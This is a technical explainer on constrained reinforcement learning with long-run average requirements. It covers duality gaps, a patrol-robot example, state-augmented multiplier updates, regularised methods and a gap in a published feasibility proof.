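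If both multipliers are below 1, $R_0$ is the most valuable place and the robot spends half its time there. That leaves only half its time for the two regions, which together require two thirds. When $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$, it spends the other half at $R_1$ and never goes to $R_2$.

If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ differ and the larger is above 1, the robot goes to the region with the larger multiplier ($R_1$ for $\lambda_1$, $R_2$ for $\lambda_2$) and stays there. If the larger multiplier is exactly 1 and the other is smaller, the robot can divide its time between $R_0$ and the region with the larger multiplier, but it still spends none of it in the other region.

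Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not discuss equal multipliers above 1. With such multipliers, $R_0$ is the worst region, so the best policies spend a zero long-run share of their time there, and any split between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is equally good. Some of these policies meet both requirements, for instance by alternating between ever longer stays in $R_1$ and $R_2$, but their long-run reward is zero.

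The only remaining choice is $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. Every step then gives the same reward wherever the robot is, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including the fair coin and parking at $R_1$ forever. A learning algorithm trained on this constant reward would have nothing to learn from. If the designer set $\lambda_1$ to 1.001 instead, the robot would park at $R_1$.

A different reward would not help either. Whatever the reward, an unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Every such policy for the patrol robot neglects one of the regions in the long run, so under any reward that depends only on the robot's current place and move, at least one unacceptable policy is optimal. With some memory, the robot could do without the coin by repeating the loop $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$, but it would have to remember which region it visited last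 and whether it has already stayed there for an extra step.

### The right price and the wrong policy

One might suspect that the patrol robot has a duality gap. To check, let $M$ be the larger of the two multipliers. The robot's best options are to stay in the region with that multiplier, worth $M$ per step, or to alternate between it and $R_0$, worth $(1+M)/2$ per step. So

$$d(\lambda)=\max\Big\{M,\ \frac{1+M}{2}\Big\}-\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{3}.$$

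For any given $M$, this is lowest when both multipliers equal $M$. With both set to $M$, it falls from 1/2 at $M=0$ to 1/3 at $M=1$, then rises to 2/3 at $M=2$. Hence $\lambda^*=(1,1)$ and $D^*=1/3$. This equals the share of time that the fair coin spends at $R_0$, so there is no gap.

The multipliers correctly measure how much reward the robot loses when a requirement is tightened. If the threshold for $R_1$ rises by 0.01, the robot has to give up 0.01 of its time at $R_0$, so the multiplier for $R_1$ is 1. But with these multipliers, the Lagrangian stays the same when the robot trades time at one location for time at another, so maximizing it doesn't determine how much to trade. For example, a robot that alternates between $R_0$ and $R_1$ spends half its time at each. Compared with the fair coin, it gains 1/6 at $R_0$ and 1/6 at $R_1$, and it loses 1/3 at $R_2$. The gains and the loss cancel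 in the Lagrangian, so its value is also 1/3.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state the general relationship between the two problems. When the gap is zero, any optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the constrained problem satisfies

$$\mathcal L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=P^*+\sum_i\lambda_i^*\big(V_i(\pi^*)-c_i\big)\ \ge\ P^*=D^*=\max_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda^*),$$

so it maximises the Lagrangian. The converse does not follow, since an infeasible policy can make up for a shortfall with extra reward or with a surplus elsewhere. If there is only one maximiser, it must be the optimal policy, provided that one exists. But some maximiser always uses no randomness, so whenever the constrained problem can only be solved with randomness, there must be ties. An agent can still get some use out of the multipliers by changing them as it runs, so that it alternates between policies that are each unacceptable on their own.

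Ties also arise with a single constraint, even in ergodic MDPs. For example, in the ergodic house with the slippery floor, each step in room B could earn a reward of 1 and incur a cost of 1, with a limit of 0.6 on the average cost. The four deterministic policies spend 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% of their time in B, so the best feasible one earns an average of 0.5 per step. A robot that always heads for B when it is in A, and tries to stay in B with probability 3/8, spends exactly 60% of its time there and earns 0.6.

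With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost limit, a step in B is worth $1-\lambda$. Below $\lambda=1$ the robot always tries to be in B and breaks the limit. Above 1 it always tries to be in A, which is feasible but earns only 0.1. The dual function is

$$d(\lambda)=\begin{cases}0.9-0.3\lambda & \lambda\le1,\\ 0.1+0.5\lambda & \lambda\ge1,\end{cases}$$

with its lowest point at $\lambda=1$, where all policies tie at 0.6. The slopes are the amounts by which the two policies miss or beat the limit, $0.6-0.9$ and $0.6-0.1$. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that the dual function in its problem, which concerns average costs, has the same form. It consists of linear pieces, each belonging to a policy without randomness, and at a kink several policies tie.

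So when there is only one limit, a designer can often meet it by setting the weight too high and accepting a large loss of reward. This is not dependable when requirements compete, as they do for the patrol robot, because raising the weight on one region reduces the time the robot spends in the other.

*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints on discounted sums, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness. This bound can fail for long-run averages. The patrol robot has two requirements on long-run averages and needs three extra actions, one in each place. If it goes from $R_0$ to $R_1$ with probability $p$, it must leave $R_1$ with probability $p$ and $R_2$ with probability $1-p$ to spend an equal share of time in each, and $p$ can be neither 0 nor 1.

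### When is the duality gap zero?

Zero duality gap, or strong duality, is standard for convex problems, but long-run averages are not concave functions of the policy. Suppose the patrol robot always goes from $R_0$ to $R_1$. If it leaves $R_1$ at once, it spends half its time there, and if it never leaves, it spends all its time there. Under the average of these two policies, the robot leaves with probability 1/2 and spends 2/3 of its time at $R_1$, but concavity would require at least 3/4.

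The standard remedy describes a policy by its occupation measure, the shares $x(s,a)$ from the linear program for the sample-path constraint. Every long-run average $V_i=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$ is linear in these shares. Without the cost limit, the program's conditions define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

In a unichain MDP with finitely many states and actions, every point $x$ of the polytope is the occupation measure of some stationary policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has no duality gap. Yu, Baek and Lee credit this result to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

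Paternain and colleagues proved strong duality for discounted sums with continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and strict feasibility. They treat the best feasible value as a function of the constraint thresholds. If this function is concave and strict feasibility holds, a general theorem of convex analysis implies that the duality gap is zero. To prove concavity, they take the best policies for two different sets of thresholds and mix their discounted occupation measures in any proportion. The mixture is the occupation measure of another policy, whose reward and constraint values are the same mixture of the original ones. This policy therefore meets the intermediate thresholds, so the best value there is at least the mixture of the two original best values.

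Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite this theorem for long-run averages, which it does not cover. Their conclusion is still correct for the patrol robot, as the direct calculation shows, but the step that mixes occupation measures can fail for averages. Another result of Paternain and colleagues, on policies represented by neural networks, can also fail for averages. If the network's action probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the intended ones in total, the discounted occupation measure changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and a tiny error can have a large effect on averages. For example, a patrol robot that starts at $R_1$ and never leaves spends all its time there, but if it leaves each region with probability 0.001 and tosses a fair coin at $R_0$, it spends about half its time at $R_2$.

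Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a discounted example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the agent must prepare for the worst case. The gap is zero if the range contains a single value and nonzero otherwise.

### A polytope with missing points

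The patrol robot's MDP is weakly communicating but not unichain, so the argument from linear programming does not apply directly. A simpler example is an agent that can stay in either of two rooms or move between them. Its polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always stay in the first room", "always stay in the second" and "always move". Stationary policies can reach all three corners and every point inside the triangle. They cannot reach the points on the edge between the two "stay" corners, because an agent following a stationary policy cannot divide its time between the rooms without moving. The set of reachable occupation measures contains both ends of that edge but not the points between them, so it is not convex.

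In *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (2005), Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a two-state example of this kind to show that stationary policies can miss boundary points. They also remark that in every weakly communicating MDP, stationary policies reach all the corners of the polytope and all the points not on its boundary (its relative interior). Yu, Baek and Lee prove this remark and derive strong duality from it for finite weakly communicating MDPs with one constraint. Their theorem requires only that some stationary policy be feasible, and it guarantees that an optimal multiplier exists.

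They show that stationary policies reach the relative interior because a point there gives a positive share to every action that can have one. The corresponding policy uses all these actions, so it links all the states that the agent can keep revisiting into one recurrent class, and its long-run shares do not depend on where the agent starts. Stationary policies also reach each corner, because it is the unique best point for some reward. An unconstrained MDP with that reward has an optimal stationary policy without randomness, which must produce the corner. The existence of such a policy helps to prove that there is no gap, and it is also why fixed weights fail for the patrol robot.

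The missing points then change neither side of the duality equation. For fixed multipliers, the weighted reward is linear in the shares and has a maximum at a corner, so the dual function is the same as for the complete polytope. For the constrained problem, if some point in the relative interior gives an average above the threshold, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the linear program's solution by blending, as they do under the sample-path constraint. If there is no such point, the threshold equals the highest average that the agent can achieve. The points that achieve it form a face of the polytope, and the best reward on that face is attained at a corner. Both sides therefore have the same values as for the complete polytope, where they are equal by linear programming duality.

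With two constraints, the argument for a threshold without room to spare fails. In the two rooms, let the reward be the share of steps spent staying in the second room, and require that this share be at most 1/2 and that the share of steps spent moving be zero. An agent that starts in the first room and follows a stationary policy can meet both constraints only by staying there, which earns 0, while the dual value is 1/2. The blending argument still works for any number of constraints if some policy meets every one with a margin, as one does for the patrol robot.

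The margin also limits how large the optimal multipliers can be. If a policy $\pi^\dagger$ clears every threshold by $C$, then zero gap implies $P^*\ge V_0(\pi^\dagger)+C\sum_i\lambda_i^*$, and therefore

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^*\ \le\ \frac{P^*-V_0(\pi^\dagger)}{C}.$$

The patrol policy that stays in a region with probability 3/4 has $V_0=1/5$ and $C=1/15$, so the multipliers sum to at most 2, and they reach this bound at $(1,1)$.

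Strong duality equates two values but does not guarantee that any stationary policy attains them, so Yu, Bae and Lee list the existence of an optimal stationary policy as a separate assumption. In the two-state example from Yu, Baek and Lee's paper, staying in the first state counts towards a requirement of 1/2 and staying in the second earns the reward. At the optimal multiplier of 1, staying in either state is worth the same and moving is worth less. The only stationary policies that maximise the Lagrangian are therefore those that end up staying in one state forever. Staying in the first state forever earns no reward, and staying in the second misses the requirement altogether. The near-optimal stationary policies, which switch rarely, are not maximisers because each switch slightly lowers the Lagrangian.

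### Multichain problems

Yu, Baek and Lee do not resolve the case of multichain MDPs. In such an MDP, there may be no stationary policy that links all the states the agent could settle in. Stationary policies may therefore fail to reach the relative interior of the polytope, and perhaps its corners. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an extreme example with two states, where the agent can't leave either state or choose which one it is in. The polytope includes every division of time between the two states, but the starting point determines the actual division.

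Strong duality over stationary policies can fail here. In the earlier example, the agent starts in room L and cannot return there from R, where each step has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0.5. The best stationary policy that meets the limit earns 0. For a multiplier $\lambda$, staying in L is worth $0.5\lambda$ and staying in R is worth $1-0.5\lambda$. The larger of these is smallest at $\lambda=1$, so the dual value is 0.5. It is still not known which multichain problems avoid this failure.

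Allowing memory closes the gap for expected averages. Mannor and Tsitsiklis recall from Puterman's textbook that, in any finite MDP, the expected shares achievable by all policies form the convex hull of those achieved by deterministic stationary policies. This set is a polytope, so linear programming duality applies. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy among all policies, including those with memory. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs a policy for any achievable shares. Like the one-bit policies of Brázdil and colleagues, this policy switches once at a random time, in this case from one stationary policy to another.

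None of this applies to the sample-path constraint in a multichain MDP, because the Lagrangian averages over runs. The irreversible gamble's expected cost exactly equals the cost limit, even though half the runs end at twice the limit. Its Lagrangian is therefore 1 for every multiplier $\lambda$, while the safe room's is $0.4+0.1\lambda$. The dual function has its minimum value of 1 for all multipliers from 0 to 6, and the agent always gambles when the multiplier is below 6. A multiplier above 6 would send the agent to the safe room, the best choice under the sample-path constraint, but no multiplier above 6 minimises the dual function.

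## How can an agent meet the constraints by adjusting the weights as it runs?

An agent that changes the weights over time can meet constraints that it could not meet with fixed weights. If the patrol robot has neglected $R_1$, it can raise the weight on $R_1$ until going there becomes worthwhile, then lower it once it has spent enough time there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm called state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning. Each policy the robot follows would break a requirement if it continued forever, but the run as a whole meets both requirements.

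The algorithm divides time into epochs of $T_0$ steps. During epoch $k$ the multipliers stay at $\lambda_k$, and the agent follows a policy $\pi(\lambda_k)$ that maximises the Lagrangian for those multipliers. At the end of the epoch, it changes each multiplier by the dual update,

$$\lambda_{i,k+1}=\Big[\lambda_{i,k}-\frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t=kT_0}^{(k+1)T_0-1}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\big)\Big]_+,$$

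where $\eta$ is a step size and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With $\eta=0.5$, an epoch whose average falls 0.1 short of the threshold raises the multiplier by 0.05, and an epoch with a surplus of 0.1 lowers it by as much. The surplus $V_i(\pi(\lambda))-c_i$ is also a slope of the dual function at $\lambda$, so the update is a noisy form of gradient descent on that function.

### One policy for all weights

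Finding $\pi(\lambda_k)$ means solving an ordinary MDP, and solving a new one every epoch would take far too long. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a single policy in advance that takes both the state and the multipliers as input. The next multipliers depend only on the current ones and on what happens during the epoch, so the state and the multipliers together form the state of a larger MDP, which is why the method is called "state-augmented".

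Training starts from randomly drawn states and multipliers. During training, the multipliers stay fixed while a standard reinforcement learning method improves the policy on the weighted reward $r_\lambda$. If training succeeds, the policy is optimal for $r_\lambda$ whatever the multipliers are.

When the agent starts running, the multipliers are zero. The agent follows the trained policy for $T_0$ steps, applies the dual update, and repeats this forever. The thresholds only add a constant to $r_\lambda$, so they matter only in the dual update, and a designer can change one without retraining the policy. However, the new threshold may lead to multipliers that were not used in training. In *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025) draw the training multipliers from simulated runs of the dual update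 instead of from a hand-picked range. They report that this substantially improves training.

### What does the theorem guarantee?

Theorem 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is about an agent that follows an exact maximiser $\pi(\lambda_k)$ in every epoch and applies the dual update after each one. It has three assumptions:

1. Strict feasibility: some policy clears every threshold by a margin $C>0$.
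2. Bounded quantities: some $B$ satisfies $|r_i(s,a)-c_i|\le B$ for all states, actions and constraints.
3. Unbiased epochs: given the multipliers, the expected average of $r_i$ over an epoch equals the long-run average of the policy in use. With $\hat r_{i,k}$ for the average of $r_i$ over epoch $k$, this means

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_{i,k}\mid\lambda_k\big]=V_i(\pi(\lambda_k)).$$

Write $\bar r_{i,T}$ for the average of $r_i$ over the first $T$ steps of the run. Under these assumptions, the run is feasible with probability one,

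$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\lim_{T\to\infty}\bar r_{i,T}\ \ge\ c_i\Big)=1\quad\text{for every } i\ge1,$$

and its expected reward is near-optimal,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_{0,T}\big]\ \ge\ P^*-\frac{\eta B^2}{2}.$$

The constraints therefore hold on the sample path, but the reward guarantee applies only to the average over runs. A smaller step size narrows the guaranteed gap but makes the multipliers adjust more slowly.

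The assumption of unbiased epochs rarely holds exactly, because each epoch starts wherever the last one ended. Suppose the patrol robot is at $R_1$ when it begins a ten-step epoch of alternating between $R_0$ and $R_2$. It spends one of the ten steps at $R_1$, although the fraction of time this policy spends there in the long run is zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for this case. It assumes that the bias can be made arbitrarily small by using longer epochs, and that the shape of the dual function meets a technical condition. The run is still feasible with probability one, but the reward gap grows by the bias in the weighted reward.

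Neither version guarantees that $\pi(\lambda_k)$ is feasible or near-optimal for any particular $k$, so the agent can't stop updating after a while and keep the latest policy. If the patrol robot did so, it would neglect at least one region forever.

### The multiplier as a memory

If a multiplier starts at zero and the update never has to cut off a negative value, then

$$\lambda_{i,k}=\frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t=0}^{kT_0-1}\big(c_i-r_i(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

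So the multiplier records the total shortfall so far. With $T_0=10$ and $\eta=0.5$, a multiplier of 1 means that the robot is 20 steps behind on its visits to that region. If the multipliers stay bounded, the shortfall per step must shrink to zero, which is the core of the feasibility proof. Cutting off negative values limits how much the agent can use an earlier surplus to offset a later shortfall.

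The patrol robot shows how this works. Here is what happens to a robot that starts at $R_0$ and always follows an exact maximiser, with ties broken arbitrarily:

| Epoch | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | alternates between $R_0$ and $R_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | alternates between $R_0$ and $R_2$ |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | alternates between $R_0$ and $R_1$ |
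| 3 | 0.08 | 0.25 | alternates between $R_0$ and $R_2$ |
| … | | | |
| 23 | 0.92 | 1.08 | parks at $R_2$ |
| 24 | 1.08 | 0.80 | moves to $R_1$ and parks there |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.92 | alternates between $R_0$ and $R_2$ |

While both multipliers are below 1, the robot spends only about a quarter of its time in each region, and both multipliers rise slowly. Once a multiplier passes 1, the robot stays in the corresponding region for an epoch.

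From then on the multipliers hover around 1. Ignoring the few steps the robot needs to change regions, an epoch of parking lowers the sum of the two multipliers by 1/6 and an epoch of alternating raises it by 1/12. The sum can hover only if the robot parks in a third of the epochs and alternates in the rest. The robot therefore spends a third of its time in each place, the same as with the fair coin, but without any randomness.

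The robot never makes up its early shortfall of about 20 steps in each region, but the shortfall doesn't grow. After 10,000 steps, it amounts to 0.2 percentage points of the robot's time.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the trained version for 1,000 epochs with the same $T_0$ and $\eta$, and plot the last 20. When the robot is at $R_1$, its probability of staying is always 0 or 1, and it jumps from 0 to 1 at epoch 989, exactly when $\lambda_1$ passes 1. The robot cannot spend exactly a third of a ten-step epoch at $R_1$, but its average over all epochs settles at a third.

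Starting the multipliers at 1 instead of 0 would let the robot skip most of the early phase in which it breaks both requirements. In a wireless network, the right starting values aren't obvious, so Uslu and colleagues train a second neural network to predict them from a description of the wireless channels.

### Learning the policy while the weights move

The usual alternative is a primal-dual method, which learns the policy and the multipliers together. Each time the multipliers change, it moves the current policy one gradient step toward the best policy for them, rather than finding that policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the patrol robot for 400,000 epochs of ten steps. The policy switched back and forth as before, and the time averages met the requirements. But $\lambda_1$ passed 1 at around epoch 382,000, and the robot only started staying at $R_1$ at around epoch 390,000.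 For those 80,000 steps, the robot was relearning behavior that a state-augmented policy has already learned, and its shortfall kept growing.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The primal-dual run used a step size of 0.0025 for the multipliers, 1/200 of the other run's, so a multiplier of 1 represented a shortfall of 4,000 steps instead of 20. Some of the extra shortfall comes from the smaller step size and not from the relearning.

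Like an agent that uses state augmentation, a primal-dual agent can't safely stop adjusting the weights after deployment. For the primal-dual agent, this means it has to keep learning. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the gradient is hard to estimate while the agent runs. Actor-critic methods make such estimates less noisy, but they work best when the policy settles, which may never happen here.

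### Does it work on larger problems?

In a larger simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, with $\eta=0.01$ and a dual update after every step. Even the worst run met all four requirements. This is good evidence for feasibility, and it goes beyond the theorem because a single step gives a very poor estimate of a long-run average. The simulation doesn't test near-optimality, because the task has no reward to maximise. The task is also fairly easy, since the requirements take up only half of the agent's time.

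Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to a team of five simulated robots that patrol six zones in the rooms along an L-shaped corridor. The zones need a robot for at least 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The robots don't share their positions. Each keeps its own copy of the multipliers and, whenever another robot is in sight or within five metres, passes on one-bit messages about which zones had a visitor. With $T_0=100$ and $\eta=0.5$, all five runs of 40,000 steps met every threshold. With a radio range much below four metres, at least one zone missed its threshold.

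Because messages can arrive late or not at all, the robots' copies of the multipliers could drift apart. To prevent this, Agorio and colleagues multiply the old multiplier by $1-\alpha$ before each update, with $\alpha=0.01$. This gradually reduces the effect of old shortfalls, but it also weakens the guarantee. With probability one, each zone's share of time is at most $\sqrt{\alpha M}$ below its threshold, where $M$ is the number of zones. For six zones that is about 0.24, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the zones with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2. The robots did far better than the bound, though there were five of them and the zones required only 2.1 robots' worth of time in total.

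*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) directly compares fixed weights with weights adjusted during the run, in a simulation of seven buildings with solar panels and batteries. The buildings minimize what they spend on electricity, but their average grid use must stay below 27% of peak demand. Each building must also meet all of its own demand in the long run, so it can't meet the limit by postponing consumption forever. These constraints require two multipliers, one for the grid limit and one for the postponed demand.

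Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 policies with different fixed pairs of multipliers, and only seven stayed within the grid limit without letting postponed demand pile up. The state-augmented buildings, which average their grid multipliers with those of their neighbours as they run, stayed within the limit in all ten runs of 3,000 steps. When the buildings didn't share multipliers, they still stayed within the limit, but only by postponing more and more demand.

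Electricity for the state-augmented buildings cost 0.086% more than with a central coordinator that saw total consumption at every step. The coordinator used the same trained policies, so this difference measures the effect of decentralisation, not the gap from the best feasible cost. Both versions used about 5% less grid power than the limit. Training took 26.7 minutes, and the same two policies, one for each type of building, worked for groups of up to 1,000 buildings.

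In wireless link scheduling, two links that share a device can't transmit successfully at the same time, so a schedule that never changes permanently shuts out the neighbours of every successful link. In *Long-Horizon Wireless Link Scheduling with State-Augmented Graph Neural Networks*, Garcia Camargo, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to choose the schedule from the interference pattern and the current multipliers. The vast majority of links got their minimum rate, and the others fell slightly short. These shortfalls don't contradict Theorem 1, because it assumes exact maximisers and unlimited time, which a real network doesn't have.

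### Can the agent settle on one policy?

A policy that never changes is easier to test before deployment and needs no updates afterwards. One way to get it is primal averaging, which combines the policies from the first $K$ epochs:

$$\bar\pi_K=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\pi(\lambda_k).$$

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that for large $K$, an agent that draws its actions from this average has the same long-run behaviour as the original run. This depends on what "average" means. If the agent draws one of the $K$ policies at random, follows it for a long time, and then draws again, its long-run averages match those of the original run. If it draws one policy at the start and keeps it, the constraints hold only in expectation over the draw, as with the policies that Wei, Li and Yang's algorithm returns.

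The most literal reading, averaging the action probabilities in each state, fails for the patrol robot. The robot parks at $R_1$ in only a sixth of all epochs, so the averaged policy stays at $R_1$ with probability 1/6, and likewise at $R_2$. Under this policy, the robot spends only 3/11 of its time (about 27%) in each region and misses both requirements. The average gives too little weight to the parking epochs, which account for half of the time the robot spends in the regions. Weighting each epoch by the time spent in the state gives a staying probability of 1/2, which is the fair coin.

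The agent also has to store all $K$ networks, which would be 400,000 for the primal-dual run, because averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour. State augmentation needs much less storage, since one network and a list of past multipliers are enough to recover every $\pi(\lambda_k)$.

Other methods change the problem so that the policy stops switching. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if the policies themselves, not just their averages, approach a feasible and near-optimal one. Ties between policies at the optimal multipliers prevent this, and regularisation can break them. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its actions are. Exactly one policy then maximises the Lagrangian for any given multipliers, and a small change in the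 multipliers changes that policy only slightly. For the patrol robot at $\lambda=(1,1)$, where all policies tie, an entropy bonus would select the fair coin.

Lu and colleagues also add a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$ to the dual function, which makes the multipliers converge faster. In the dual update, this penalty has the same effect as the leak in the robot team's memory. Regularisation lowers the reward by at most the order of $\tau$ and allows a constraint violation of the order of $\mu$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the thresholds, the designer sets $\tau$ and $\mu$ proportional to $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ takes more computation.

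If the algorithm solves the regularised MDP accurately before each dual update, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Taking a single policy step per dual update is simpler to run, but the proven bound is then $1/\varepsilon^5$, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if the starting policy is already good. Lu and colleagues describe $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ as the best rate for a primal-dual method that doesn't assume the agent could start in any state. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the three bounds are ten thousand, ten billion and ten million evaluations, ignoring constants.

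These results are for discounted problems with constraints on expected sums, and they don't apply to long-run averages, because the bounds contain powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out the cost of regularisation for a single limit on discounted cost. They start from the observation that if the policy is held fixed, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero whenever the cost is under the limit and as large as allowed whenever the cost is over it. Their method replaces this jump with a smooth response, and a parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the multiplier reacts. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the policy and the multiplier converge if the reaction is weak enough. If the multiplier's upper bound is large enough, the policy they converge to satisfies

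$$\text{violation}\ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{\beta\sigma},\qquad \text{reward gap}\ \le\ \frac{\beta\bar C^2}{4}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the margin by which some policy beats the limit, $\Delta$ is an upper bound on how much more reward any other policy could earn than that one, and $\bar C$ is the highest possible discounted cost. Rewards include the entropy bonus. A larger $\beta$ lowers the bound on the violation and raises the bound on the reward gap by the same factor. Convergence requires a small $\beta$, which weakens the bound on the violation. Yu and colleagues show that one value of $\beta$ can remove both errors, but calculating it requires knowing the optimal multiplier in advance.

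## Why does feasibility hold with probability one, and how strong is the near-optimality claim?

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that if an agent follows exact maximisers and keeps updating its multipliers, its run meets every requirement with probability one and its expected reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best feasible value. The feasibility result is correct under their assumptions, but their proof has a gap. An older theorem about queues closes the gap and, once the constant $B$ is corrected, also strengthens the near-optimality result.

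The surplus on requirement $i$ in epoch $k$ is $g_{i,k}=\hat r_{i,k}-c_i$, which is negative if there is a shortfall, and $g_k$ is the vector of all $m$ surpluses. The dual update is then $\lambda_{k+1}=[\lambda_k-\eta g_k]_+$.

### From multipliers to shortfalls

Replacing a negative number with zero can only raise it, so $\lambda_{i,k+1}\ge\lambda_{i,k}-\eta g_{i,k}$. Adding this up over the first $K$ epochs and rearranging gives

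$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(c_i-\hat r_{i,k}\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{i,K}-\lambda_{i,0}}{\eta K}.$$

The left side is the average shortfall over the first $KT_0$ steps, and the inequality holds on every run. Stopping partway through an epoch changes the average by an amount that vanishes as the run gets longer. So a run meets requirement $i$ whenever $\lambda_{i,K}/K$ tends to zero. The requirement would still hold in the limit if the multiplier grew without bound, for example like $\sqrt K$.

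### Why large multipliers shrink

Let $\|\lambda\|$ be the length of the vector of multipliers, the square root of the sum of their squares, and let $G$ be an upper bound on $\|g_k\|$. Since cutting off negative values never makes the vector longer,

$$\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2\ \le\ \|\lambda_k\|^2-2\eta\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}\,g_{i,k}+\eta^2G^2.$$

The sum in the middle is the weighted surplus. If it is large and positive, the multipliers shrink.

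The strictly feasible policy $\pi^\dagger$ ensures this, even though the agent never follows it. The policy $\pi(\lambda_k)$ maximises the Lagrangian, so its Lagrangian is at least that of $\pi^\dagger$:

$$V_0(\pi(\lambda_k))+\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}\big(V_i(\pi(\lambda_k))-c_i\big)\ \ge\ V_0(\pi^\dagger)+C\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}.$$

Let $R$ be the most by which any policy's average reward can exceed $V_0(\pi^\dagger)$. The expected weighted surplus is then at least $C\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}-R$. Writing $\mathcal H_k$ for the history of the run up to epoch $k$, this gives the drift of the multipliers:

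$$\mathbb E\big[\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2-\|\lambda_k\|^2\mid\mathcal H_k\big]\ \le\ \eta^2G^2+2\eta R-2\eta C\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}.$$

The right side is negative once the multipliers add up to more than $(R+\eta G^2/2)/C$. With multipliers this large, the requirements dominate the weighted reward, so the agent picks a policy that exceeds them.

For the patrol robot, the policy that stays in a region with probability 3/4 gives $C=1/15$ and $R=0.5-0.2=0.3$. The largest value of $\|g_k\|^2$ is 5/9, which occurs when the robot spends a whole epoch in one region. At $\eta=0.5$, the drift is therefore negative once the two multipliers sum to more than about 6.6. In practice their sum stays around 2, so the bound is conservative.

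The theorem assumes that epoch averages are unbiased given the current multipliers, but the drift argument in this step requires the slightly stronger assumption that they are unbiased given the whole history. The near-optimality proof also requires the assumption to hold for the main reward $r_0$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use both stronger forms in their proofs.

### A gap in the published proof

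In the published proof, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues first argue that the multipliers are tight, meaning that for any small $\delta$ there is a bounded region that contains $\lambda_k$ with probability above $1-\delta$ at every epoch $k$. They then derive feasibility from tightness by contradiction. If the run missed a requirement with some probability $\beta$, the multiplier would repeatedly exceed every bound on those runs. They conclude that at particular epochs the multiplier must be large with probability $\beta$, which would contradict tightness.

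That last inference fails because different runs can have large multipliers at different epochs. Suppose the epochs fall into blocks of doubling length, with block $n$ starting at epoch $2^n$. Block $n$ has an excursion with probability $1/n$, independently of the other blocks. During an excursion, the run falls short of a requirement by some amount $b$ in every epoch of the block's first half and exceeds it by $b$ in every epoch of the second half. In all other blocks, it meets the requirement exactly.

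The multiplier is zero except during an excursion, and the chance of being in one tends to zero, so the multipliers are tight. But the excursion probabilities sum to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma there are infinitely many excursions with probability one. Halfway through an excursion in block $n$, the run is at epoch $1.5\times2^n$ and has built up a shortfall of $b\times2^{n-1}$, an average of $b/3$ per epoch. The average shortfall therefore reaches $b/3$ infinitely often, and the run breaks the requirement with probability one.

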